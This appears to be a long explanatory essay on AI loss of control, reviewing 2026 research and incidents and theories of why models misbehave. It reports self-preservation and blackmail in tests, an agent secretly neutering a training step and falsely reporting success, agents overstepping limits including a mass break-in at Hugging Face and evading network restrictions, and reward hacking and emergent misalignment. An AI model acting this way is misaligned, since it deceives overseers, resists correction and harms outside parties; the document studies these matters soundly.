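A developer can fix a model's behaviour in a well-known test without fixing it elsewhere. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, describes tests in which every model, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, acted to protect itself or another model. Their methods included making deliberate errors, disabling shutdown processes and copying out model weights. Haiku 4.5 could therefore pass the blackmail test and still show self-preservation in a different one.

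Safety benchmarks often disagree, so a model that ranks safest on one may do badly on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

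In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures. In one simulation, an agent worked on a fictional research project at an AI company. The team planned to train a model in a way that the agent believed would remove its ability to withdraw consent. The agent had objected twice, and the project leader had told it the decision was final. In one run, the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, secretly altered the training job so that the disputed step did nothing, then reported that the job had succeeded. It admitted this only when the leader asked pointed questions.

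Twelve AI models interfered without permission in 100 of 240 runs. Every model sometimes did so openly, for instance by putting the job on hold and telling the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never hid theirs in 200 runs.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models. They searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and refined this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody has found the scenarios in which it behaves badly more often. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test changed its behaviour.

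The most notorious behaviour from the 2025 experiments has disappeared from some companies' models, and most models in this study were open about interfering. But they still overruled the people in charge quite often.

### The incidents of 2026

In the most serious known case, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, between 11 and 13 July. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

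METR found that the agents seemed to be trying more to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked than to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them.

Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had breached three real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly, some as far back as April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. The fault lay at least partly with deployment, because people had given agents with hacking skills a route to real targets. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

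Several other agents also probed or used systems they should not have. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed American government websites over the summer, and in another case that year an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models.

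Lynch and colleagues describe a smaller case involving Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts that is maintained largely by volunteers. After a maintainer rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

Incidents like these show that agents can do such things, but not how often they do, since nobody counts the uneventful runs. The UK's AI Security Institute has published some rates. In one set of 122 runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 runs, so about 92% of the runs had none. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had also tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary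 users should see far fewer attacks because the usual safeguards would be on, but the increase between models suggests that overreach doesn't automatically decline as models improve.

### When an agent loses track of its limits

An agent may also break a rule because the rule is no longer in the text it is working from. When an agent on a long job summarises its earlier work, the summary records what the agent has done and what remains, but can easily omit what it must not do and still seem complete.

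*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers simulated 16 kinds of routine work, such as sorting email, issuing refunds and repairing databases. Every task was legitimate, and the agent always had a permitted way to proceed. The researchers varied whether the agent was under pressure, whether its working text still included the limits on its authority, and whether the software made forbidden actions possible. They ran five models 1,800 times in total and counted only forbidden actions that took effect, whether or not the agent intended them. The paper calls these actions loss of control, but most of them would be deviation in the terms used by Stix and her co-authors.

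The first experiment covered six kinds of work. For each combination, the table shows the share of 300 runs in which the agent overstepped.

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the text | 0% | 9% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

The zeros are expected, because an agent can't take an action that the software doesn't offer. The informative comparison is between 9% and 55%. Pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49% to 61% when the limits were missing and a forbidden action was possible.

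The researchers then tried ten other kinds of work, always under pressure and with a forbidden action available. Agents overstepped in 62% of 250 runs when the limits were missing, and in none of 250 matching runs when the limits were present. Across models, the rate without limits ranged from 30% to 92%. To check whether summarising itself caused the overstepping, they took four kinds of work in which overstepping was common and gave agents summaries that kept the limits. Agents overstepped in none of these 100 runs, compared with 87% of runs when the summaries left the limits out.

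In one task, an agent was supposed to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software, then wait for approval from the manager in charge. A summary of the task included the goal but left out the need for approval, so the agent restored the earlier version without waiting.

This is strong evidence that missing limits caused most of the overstepping in these simulations. It doesn't show how often real summaries lose limits, because the researchers removed them deliberately. The agents placed a binding order with a supplier in 80% of runs. Even if an agent can't disobey a rule it no longer has, a sensible employee who had lost her instructions would have asked first. In the first experiment, agents that could see the limits still overstepped in 28 of 300 runs, so keeping the rules in the text won't always be enough.

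Agents have also acted against their instructions outside simulations. Li and colleagues cite an incident in which an agent's software dropped a user's safety instruction while condensing its history. The agent then took destructive actions against the user's explicit wishes and resisted attempts to stop it.

### Were the agents serving a task or themselves?

Agents might act against their instructions because they pursue an assigned task too far, or because they are trying to keep themselves running. Clearer instructions and better-enforced limits should help in the first case but might do little in the second.

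Overzealousness explains most of these cases better. The agents in *The Missing Boundary* had nothing to gain for themselves by placing orders or restoring old software. The matplotlib agent was trying to get its code accepted. METR's finding about Hugging Face also fits, since the agents were trying to find out how an assigned test would be scored, although the assignment didn't include breaking into another company. Such findings about motive are uncertain because investigators rely heavily on what agents write, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

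The shutdown tests mostly fit this reading too. According to the theory of instrumental goals, staying on helps with almost any unfinished task, so an agent that is only trying to finish its work can look as if it is trying to preserve itself. Once the work is done, only an agent that is trying to preserve itself should still resist shutdown. When the DeepMind team asked models to shut down after the last maths problem, the models always complied.

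The blackmail experiment is harder to explain this way. In one variation, the researchers gave the models no goal and told them that the replacement system would share their aims. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others argued that the company would be worse off without them. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* provides the best evidence that newer models act to survive, because it describes models protecting themselves or others in ways that overrode the goals users had given them. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and none of the real incidents clearly shows an agent acting to survive.

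Some behaviour fits neither reading. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In some runs it helped him conceal the payment. In one run, after he had told it to stop, it sent details to a lawyer and warned the investors. Gemini's interference with the training job likewise looks like an objection on principle. The principles presumably came from training, so this falls short of goal autonomy, but the agent still overruled its operator. Many people would approve of the warning to the investors, though they might not if the agent had misread the accounts.

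### How close people are to losing control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents could not yet operate autonomously for long periods. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. The worrying behaviours had mostly appeared in laboratories, where models usually failed in basic ways or people caught them. Evidence that agents would collude with one another was also limited.

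Later events have undermined much of this reasoning. By May, the longest time horizon was at least 16 hours. In July, hundreds of agents cooperated in a days-long attack on a real company, and their developer did not identify them as the attackers until the attack was over.

The conclusion itself has held up better. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents behind the July break-in and the misconfigured tests, and could still switch them off. No agent in these cases is known to have set up a lasting copy of itself beyond its owner's reach. Under the Apollo researchers' definitions, the attack on Hugging Face counts as a deviation unless it did more than about $1.4 billion in damage. Under the European code's wording, however, OpenAI had clearly lost control for a time. But people's safety now depends less on agents being incompetent and more on someone noticing what they are doing and stopping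 them in time.

Experts disagree about the future partly because they have different expectations about what AI will be able to do, what it will tend to do and where people will deploy it. Stix and colleagues think society is very likely to face a threat of losing control of AI eventually. They expect competition to push AI into more critical systems with broader permissions, where even a well-aligned system could malfunction. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments about shutdown don't support fears of an existential catastrophe without much stronger assumptions and evidence. For example, an AI that cared about people at all would have a reason to accept shutdown if carrying on would destroy them.

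Surveys have tried to measure this disagreement, but their estimates are rough. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One group gave a median 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause such an outcome in any way. The second possibility includes the first, so it can't be less likely. The researchers also answered before any of the experiments or incidents described here.

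## What machines learn from human society

An agent that blackmails a supervisor or warns investors about a dishonest founder is doing something people have often done and written about. Neither act was part of the agent's assignment, so the behavior may come from what the underlying model learned from people.

### Reading, ratings and shared work

Machines can learn from people by reading what they have written, by having them rate their output, and by working alongside them. So far, machines have done far more reading than working.

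Pretraining on human text gives a model an enormous amount of knowledge. It also teaches the model manners and norms, because texts show how people treat each other and what others think of that behavior, and it exposes the model to the aims of everyone described in them. But pretraining doesn't reliably teach the model what is true. Bengio and colleagues point out in the paper that proposed the Scientist AI that a claim's appearance in the training text shows only that somebody wrote it. Asking the model to make only true statements doesn't fully solve this, because people who are told to be truthful sometimes lie or make mistakes, and the model has learned from their writing too.

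Training on human ratings teaches a model manners and norms better than knowledge. Heylighen notes that it would take far too many ratings to teach a model everything it knows. Raters know whether they like an answer but often can't tell whether it is right, so a model can learn to please people instead of helping them. Heylighen considers this a more realistic danger than a machine that seeks power, and cites cases of chatbots encouraging users' delusions. Ratings are also a poor way to teach a model its aims, because a model that serves people and one that only seems to can earn the same score.

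A cook learns by working in a kitchen whom to ask, which rules can be relaxed on a busy night and what everyone is trying to achieve together. Today's models hardly learn this way. Developers usually freeze a model's weights after training, so a conversation changes only the saved text. An agent can keep notes on how a colleague likes things done, but it loses what it learned if someone deletes the notes.

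### Do models copy people's aims or their morals?

Bengio and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate people is dangerous in itself. Much of what people write serves goals they often don't state. To predict such text well, a model has to infer what the writer or character wants, and when it continues the text, it produces words that serve the same goal. People generally want to stay alive, and many want more freedom or power, so a model that imitates them will sometimes write as if it wanted these things. If the model is running inside an agent, the agent's software may turn those words into actions.

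Developers try to keep the model imitating someone kind and honest, but they can't foresee every conversation, and an unusual one may lead it to imitate a different sort of person. Imitating people also wouldn't limit the model to human ability. It learns from nearly everyone who writes, rather than from one person, and it can search faster than people can, use software tools and run as many copies of itself at once.

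Heylighen draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Public documents contain far more condemnations of murder and theft than plans for them, so he expects a model that imitates these documents to behave decently. Estep also thinks current models already largely share human values. He sees the main problem as choosing which human values to pass on.

Both arguments can be right, because the same books contain both moral and immoral behaviour. A crime novel that condemns a murderer also describes how he plans the murder, and a good predictor learns to write both. Heylighen gives a good reason to expect decent behaviour most of the time, while Bengio and colleagues explain why it might not last in every situation. Their argument also has a gap, because representing a goal is different from having it. A biographer can explain why Napoleon wanted to invade Russia without sharing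 that goal. How much this difference matters in practice depends on how easily a model slips into a bad character and how long it stays in it.

### How narrow bad examples spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can take on a bad character surprisingly easily. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, on a small set of about 6,000 requests for help with computer code, with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model gave malicious advice and argued that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

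Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither had this effect. The security holes themselves therefore can't explain the change. The change seems to depend on what the holes imply about whoever slipped them in without being asked.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on bad advice also produces it. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

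Later studies have measured the effect in models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four of these models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers in the same fields. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% after training on medical, financial or sports examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports more than 40% for a small open model trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

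These studies used different questions and different definitions of a misaligned answer, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The questions were also chosen to bring out bad behaviour. But the comparison with good answers in the same fields convincingly shows that the bad content made the difference.

The effect is also fragile. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, and only one of its six models became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code by training it further on about 200 good examples. A company that trains its models on varied data and tests them broadly may therefore never see the problem. A small business that fine-tunes a model on its own records, some of which contain bad advice, is more likely to see it.

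### Where the bad character comes from

To find an explanation, Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about two million patterns, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They compared these patterns before and after the bad training, and picked out 1,000 that had grown stronger. Ten of those affected misaligned behaviour the most. Strengthening one of these ten, which they called the "toxic persona", made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

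Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. Its answers became more broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy". The reward was only a number, and the researchers hadn't shown the model any examples of malicious writing, so it had probably learned the character earlier.

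Vetter and colleagues looked for the source of the misalignment by searching a million web documents for text that strongly activated the patterns behind it. They found many stories about villains and domination. Models fine-tuned on these documents did not reliably become misaligned, but they did when the researchers first had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers.

A model can read a great deal about evil without becoming evil. One possible reason is that it learns about villains from a story about them, but learns how the assistant behaves from a villainous answer to a user. Vetter and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that models learn more readily from text written by other models.

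### Changing what models read about AI

Stories about machines might be a special case, because a model learns early on that it is supposed to be an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion words and word pieces. The researchers varied only what the text said about AI.

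The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had filtered out most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of new documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's new documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

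The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The new documents covered the situations in the first set of questions, but not those in the second.

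| What the model read | Situations covered by the new documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus bad AI examples | 51% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus good AI examples | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the figures of 45% and 51% are close to chance. The six-point gap between them is poor evidence that bad examples make a model more misaligned, and the gap disappeared in the other situations. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations they didn't describe.

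Most of that difference remained after further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. When also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model first trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model first trained on bad examples now did better than the one first trained on ordinary text. Perhaps it had learned to recognise bad behaviour more clearly, which made that behaviour easier to train away.

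This is good evidence that what a model reads about AI affects its answers. It is weaker evidence about how an agent would act, since choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well through hours of work. Adding the good examples only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the models lost at most four percentage points on ordinary tests of ability.

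### A model as an author with many characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an explanation for most of these results. They compare a language model to an author who can write a vast number of characters. In their account, the model learns these characters, or personas, during pretraining, from real people, fictional ones and machines. Later training picks out one of them, the helpful assistant, and refines it. When people use a chatbot, they are mostly talking to that character.

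On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who hides security holes in a customer's code is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more careless or malicious in general. If the customer asked for insecure code, writing it shows only that the assistant follows instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. The child learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

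The theory also explains some strange effects unrelated to morality. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. In another, a Claude model running a small business told a customer it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would train an AI to say this, but a human shopkeeper in a story might say it.

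Marks and colleagues don't know whether the theory fully explains how AI systems behave. At one extreme, the model only simulates characters, and an AI system has no goals beyond those of the assistant it portrays. At the other, the model has its own goals and plays the assistant because doing so serves them. In the first case, making AI safe is mostly a matter of giving the assistant a good character, but in the second, a charming assistant would be little evidence that the model's own goals are safe.

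Marks and colleagues also warn that the evidence may be lopsided, because researchers find it easiest to interpret the parts of a model that correspond to human ideas and may be missing the rest. The theory is also rather flexible, since almost any behaviour resembles some character in the world's literature. When a model does something no character would do, such as declaring a correct sum wrong straight after checking it, they attribute it to limited ability. The best support comes from predictions that could have failed, such as the prediction that openly asking for insecure code would prevent the wider misalignment.

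### Copying survival or reasoning towards it

People disagree about what this means for models that protect themselves. Estep thinks the reported cases are mimicry. The models were trained on many accounts of people trying to stay alive, and they reproduce that behavior. The alternative explanation is means-end reasoning, in which the agent works out that staying switched on would help it achieve its other goals.

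Some bad behaviour is clearly mimicry. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it, stopping partway through a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model finished the sentence with "making paperclips". It is hard to imagine training that rewards a model for wanting to make paperclips, but making them is the standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

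The earlier experiments give mixed evidence about why models try to preserve themselves. Models readily shut down once they had finished their maths problems, which fits the idea that they preserve themselves as a means to an end. But models with no assigned goal still resorted to blackmail, which looks more like behaviour learned from thrillers.

A better test would separately vary how useful survival is to the agent's task and how dramatic the situation is. Researchers could give an agent a dull job, such as renaming files, and announce a shutdown either before or after it finished. For each timing, half the runs would deliver the news in an emotional exchange of emails and half in a line of a technical log. If the agent was reasoning from its task, it should resist mainly when the job was unfinished. If it was copying stories, it should resist mainly when the news came in the emotional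 emails. Researchers could then repeat the test on models trained on text without stories of machines fighting for their lives, filtered like that of Tice and colleagues. They couldn't also remove every account of people trying to survive, because too little text would remain.

Even this might not settle the matter, because the people in the training text also reason from ends to means. An actor who had to play a chess grandmaster and win real games would need to be good at chess. Similarly, a model that imitates a competent planner well enough will work out, by reasoning as well as copying, that it has to stay switched on.

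The supervisor who receives the blackmail threat is no better off if the agent is only imitating its training text. Estep similarly thinks that when AI agents compete destructively, the origin of the behaviour might matter little in the long run. The origin matters more to people trying to prevent such behaviour. If an agent is mimicking its training text, better examples in that text should help. But an agent could also work out that staying switched on would help it achieve its goal. It could reason this way wherever staying on is useful, including in situations nobody has written about, and such reasoning should become more effective as models improve. To prevent it, developers would have to change what the agent is trying to achieve, or make sure that accepting shutdown never counts against the agent.

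### Growing up among people

The mathematician David Mumford, who has also worked on computer vision, thinks machines lack a kind of learning that text cannot replace. In *AIs and Humans with Agency* (Mumford, 2026), he argues that people take about 20 years to learn to act well among others. By the age of four or five, children understand that other people have their own thoughts and wishes. They also begin to remember past events and imagine future ones. They can play together in a way that everyone enjoys, which Mumford thinks takes much the same understanding as being a good colleague. They don't learn to make complicated plans, with alternatives in case something goes wrong, until adolescence.

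Mumford connects this to brain development. Long-distance connections between brain areas need a layer of insulation to work well, and this insulation grows fastest in the first five years of life and again in adolescence. Many of these connections link the areas that perceive the world to the areas at the front of the brain that plan. He thinks a language model resembles the perceiving areas but has no equivalent of the planning areas.

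He concludes that reading about society is different from learning one's place in it. People learn their place by making mistakes their reading hadn't prepared them for, and by seeing how others react. One of his examples is an AI that Anthropic put in charge of an office vending machine. As a joke, an employee asked it for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal. The AI took this as a sign of general demand, ordered a supply of cubes and lost money when they didn't sell. A new employee would probably have got the joke, or at least asked someone.

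Mumford therefore wants AI to start work as an apprentice. He imagines one central language model connected to many agents, each assigned to learn a single workplace. An agent would learn its colleagues' jobs and personalities and remember its own history there, especially its mistakes. He admits that finding training data for this may be the hardest part. Machines learned games by playing against themselves, but they can't learn office politics that way. Novels are the nearest thing to a simulation of social life, and he isn't sure that models can learn enough from them.

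The comparison with the brain is suggestive, but it doesn't show that a machine must develop in the same order or at the same speed. Coding agents were already changing working software when Mumford wrote that language models had not made decisions affecting the real world, so he understates what current systems do. Machines can also pool their experience. A thousand copies that each worked for one week would together collect about 19 years of it.

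But some lessons can't be divided among copies like this. If an agent breaks a promise, its colleagues may stop trusting it months later, when none of the thousand copies would still be there to notice. An apprentice can also lose a job or the respect of others, and it is unclear what a machine would have to lose. Mumford worries that AI agents will have power without any understanding of care for others, which he considers the other basic drive of living things.

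The practical part of his proposal doesn't depend on whether an agent resembles a brain. Apprentices begin with small tasks and earn permission to do more as people see how they behave, and a company could treat an agent the same way. But apprentices also pick up the habits of their workshop, and an agent that learned its norms in a firm that cuts corners would learn to cut corners too.

### Goals borrowed from culture

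Cédric Colas and colleagues argue in *Language and Culture Internalization for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (2022) that social learning could also help a machine choose its own goals. "Autotelic" agents set themselves goals, practise achieving them and judge whether they have succeeded. On their own, they tend to choose goals close to what they have already seen, such as moving a block to a new position. Children go much further, partly because other people talk to them. The paper builds on the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children gradually turn conversations with adults into a way of thinking for themselves.

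*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020), an earlier paper by Colas and colleagues, describes a simple agent that moved around a simulated room full of objects. A programmed partner described in short sentences what the agent had just done, and the agent used these descriptions as goals. It then recombined the words into goals the partner had never mentioned. For example, after learning to grow animals by bringing them food or water, the agent could set itself the goal of growing a plant. At first it brought plants food as often as water, since both worked on animals, but with practice it learned that plants needed water.

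This agent comes closer to goal autonomy than one that only carries out requests. It invented the goal of growing a plant itself, but it could do so only because it had learned a language from someone else. A machine that had learned from a whole culture could draw on the ambitions people have described, from curing a disease to founding a religion. Learning from society would then make it less dependent on instructions, roughly as it does for children.

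The programmers still decided that the agent should invent goals and practise them. Its final goal was arguably to explore, and growing plants was only a way to do that. Much the same is true of people, whose curiosity comes from evolution, yet few would say that a botanist's interest in plants is therefore not her own. The stronger objection is that the agent could not judge whether a goal was worth having. A culture contains both goals and standards for judging them, but the standards conflict, and a machine that learned them would still have to choose which to apply.

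### Learning from experience instead

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, expect machines to depend less and less on human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system that learns only from people can't go far beyond what people know. They suggest that a machine trained to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained nature by spirits, and that one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To do better, either machine would have had to make predictions, run experiments and learn from the results.

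Their model is how machines learned to play games. In 2017, Silver and colleagues trained a program called AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go using only the rules and games against itself. They compared it with a similar program trained on the games of human experts. The self-taught program predicted the experts' moves less accurately but played better.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn like this in the wider world, over months or years, with rewards based on real results instead of a person's opinion. A rater can say whether a cake recipe sounds good, but someone has to bake the cake and eat it to find out whether it tastes good. A health assistant could similarly learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

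Machines that learn from experience rather than from people could find things nobody has thought of, and would have less reason to flatter raters. They might also pick up less of people's greed and vindictiveness. But Bengio and colleagues argue that systems trained to maximise a reward have their own reason to preserve themselves and gain power, because both help to secure the reward. An agent might even take control of whatever measures its success. Learning from experience would therefore remove the self-preservation that machines copy from people but strengthen the kind that comes from pursuing a reward. It would also take away the moral examples that might have restrained it.

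Such a machine would also be harder to understand. Marks and colleagues are fairly hopeful about detecting deception inside current models, because a deceptive assistant seems to use the same internal patterns as deceptive characters in its training text. Researchers can learn to recognise those patterns from examples. A machine that had discovered deception by trial and error might represent it in a way that matches nothing in human writing. Silver and Sutton themselves accept that moving away from human data may make AI harder to interpret.

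Results in the world are also easier to measure than what people care about. Bengio and colleagues tell a story, which they say is probably invented, about a factory that was given a quota for the number of nails and made many tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, it made a few enormous ones. An assistant rewarded for its user's step count might likewise urge someone with a bad knee to keep walking. Silver and Sutton propose letting people's reactions adjust the reward. If a machine was making too many paper clips, signs of human concern would change its goal before it used up the Earth's resources. This could work for mistakes that people notice in time, but the reward would again depend on a rater's opinion, which the machine would have a reason to influence.

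Developers already combine the two approaches, and training an agent on tasks can change the character it learned from human text. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks, it learned to cheat and became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though it did not become broadly malicious.

Silver and Sutton think the need to learn from the physical world will naturally slow all this down, since even a very intelligent machine has to wait for the results of a drug trial. But much of what agents now practise is software, where an attempt may take only minutes and thousands can run at once.

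## Whether a machine that understands people will let them correct it

Silver and Sutton expect signs of human concern to redirect a machine before it does much damage. This could work only if the machine recognised the concern and changed what it was doing in response. Machines have become good at recognising what people want, but it is much less clear whether that makes them easier to correct.

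### Failures that better understanding would prevent

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about an imaginary device that grants wishes without understanding them. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The person should have specified that she had to be alive and unhurt, along with many other things nobody would think to say.

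Many feared AI failures are like this. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner because the instructions leave out something any employee would know. A machine that understood people as well as a sensible employee does would fill in such gaps and ask when a request could reasonably mean two things. If misreadings cause most of the danger, machines should become safer as they become more capable. Today's language models give this hope some support, since hardly anyone would expect one to suggest blowing up the building.

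Their understanding has been uneven, though. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) reviews studies that gave language models psychologists' tests of theory of mind, which include spotting a false belief or an indirect request. The best models sometimes beat people, but the results depended heavily on how researchers worded the questions. These studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to newer models.

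### Learning preferences from behaviour

Engineers normally give a machine a goal that it treats as certain. Stuart Russell thinks any fixed goal will leave something out, because nobody can write down everything people care about. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from what people do.

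*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) illustrates this kind of learning with a risotto. A cook doesn't tell the machine how much butter she likes, but she chooses between pairs of recipes. The machine starts with a wide range of possible curves for how her enjoyment depends on the amount of butter, and drops those that contradict her choices. After eight choices it has a rough idea of her taste, and after 30 a much better one.

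If she never makes a mistake, her choices show only how she ranks the recipes. Someone who slightly dislikes extra butter and someone who can't stand it would make the same choices. A machine deciding whether to take a risk needs more than this ranking, because the decision depends on how bad the bad outcome would be.

The approach also works on harder problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) mentions a system that learned to assist in the computer game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. But someone stacking blocks gives much clearer evidence of what she wants than someone deciding whether to leave her job.

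### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether a machine like the one Russell proposes would let people turn it off. In their game, a robot has thought of something to do for a person. It can act at once without her oversight, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her, but it isn't sure whether she would like the result.

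A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the robot should choose. Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks her, she makes the wrong decision with probability e.

Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1) on average. If the robot asks, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e) on average. So asking is better than acting at once only when p is below 1 − e. The table shows the values if she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

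| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

When the robot is 99% sure that an action is good, it no longer asks the person, because she is more likely to stop a good action by mistake than the action is to be bad.

If the person never made mistakes, the robot would have a reason to ask her before acting unless it was certain whether its action would be good for her. She would switch it off only when the action was bad for her, and the robot's goal is to avoid such actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a perfectly rational person, whatever the robot believes about her preferences. They also prove that a robot that is certain what she wants will defer only if she is perfectly rational. They don't think a robot should always defer, since a self-driving car taking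 a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Benavoli and colleagues study a machine that learns a person's preferences from their choices, and also find that it will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person wants.

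In this model, understanding people better weakens a machine's reason to defer to them. As the machine learns more about what they want, it will usually become more confident and have less reason to ask. It may also notice more of their mistakes and raise its estimate of e.

If the robot's confidence is justified and it is right 99% of the time, the person is better off by 0.4 on average when it doesn't ask. But if it is 99% confident about actions that are good only 40% of the time, acting without asking loses the person 2 on average, whereas asking would have gained them 3.5.

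Higher stakes give the robot more reason to ask. If the harm from a bad action were 1,000 instead of 10, the robot would keep asking until it was about 99.95% confident. But this protects people only if the robot recognises that the harm would be so large, and a machine with a poor model of people might not.

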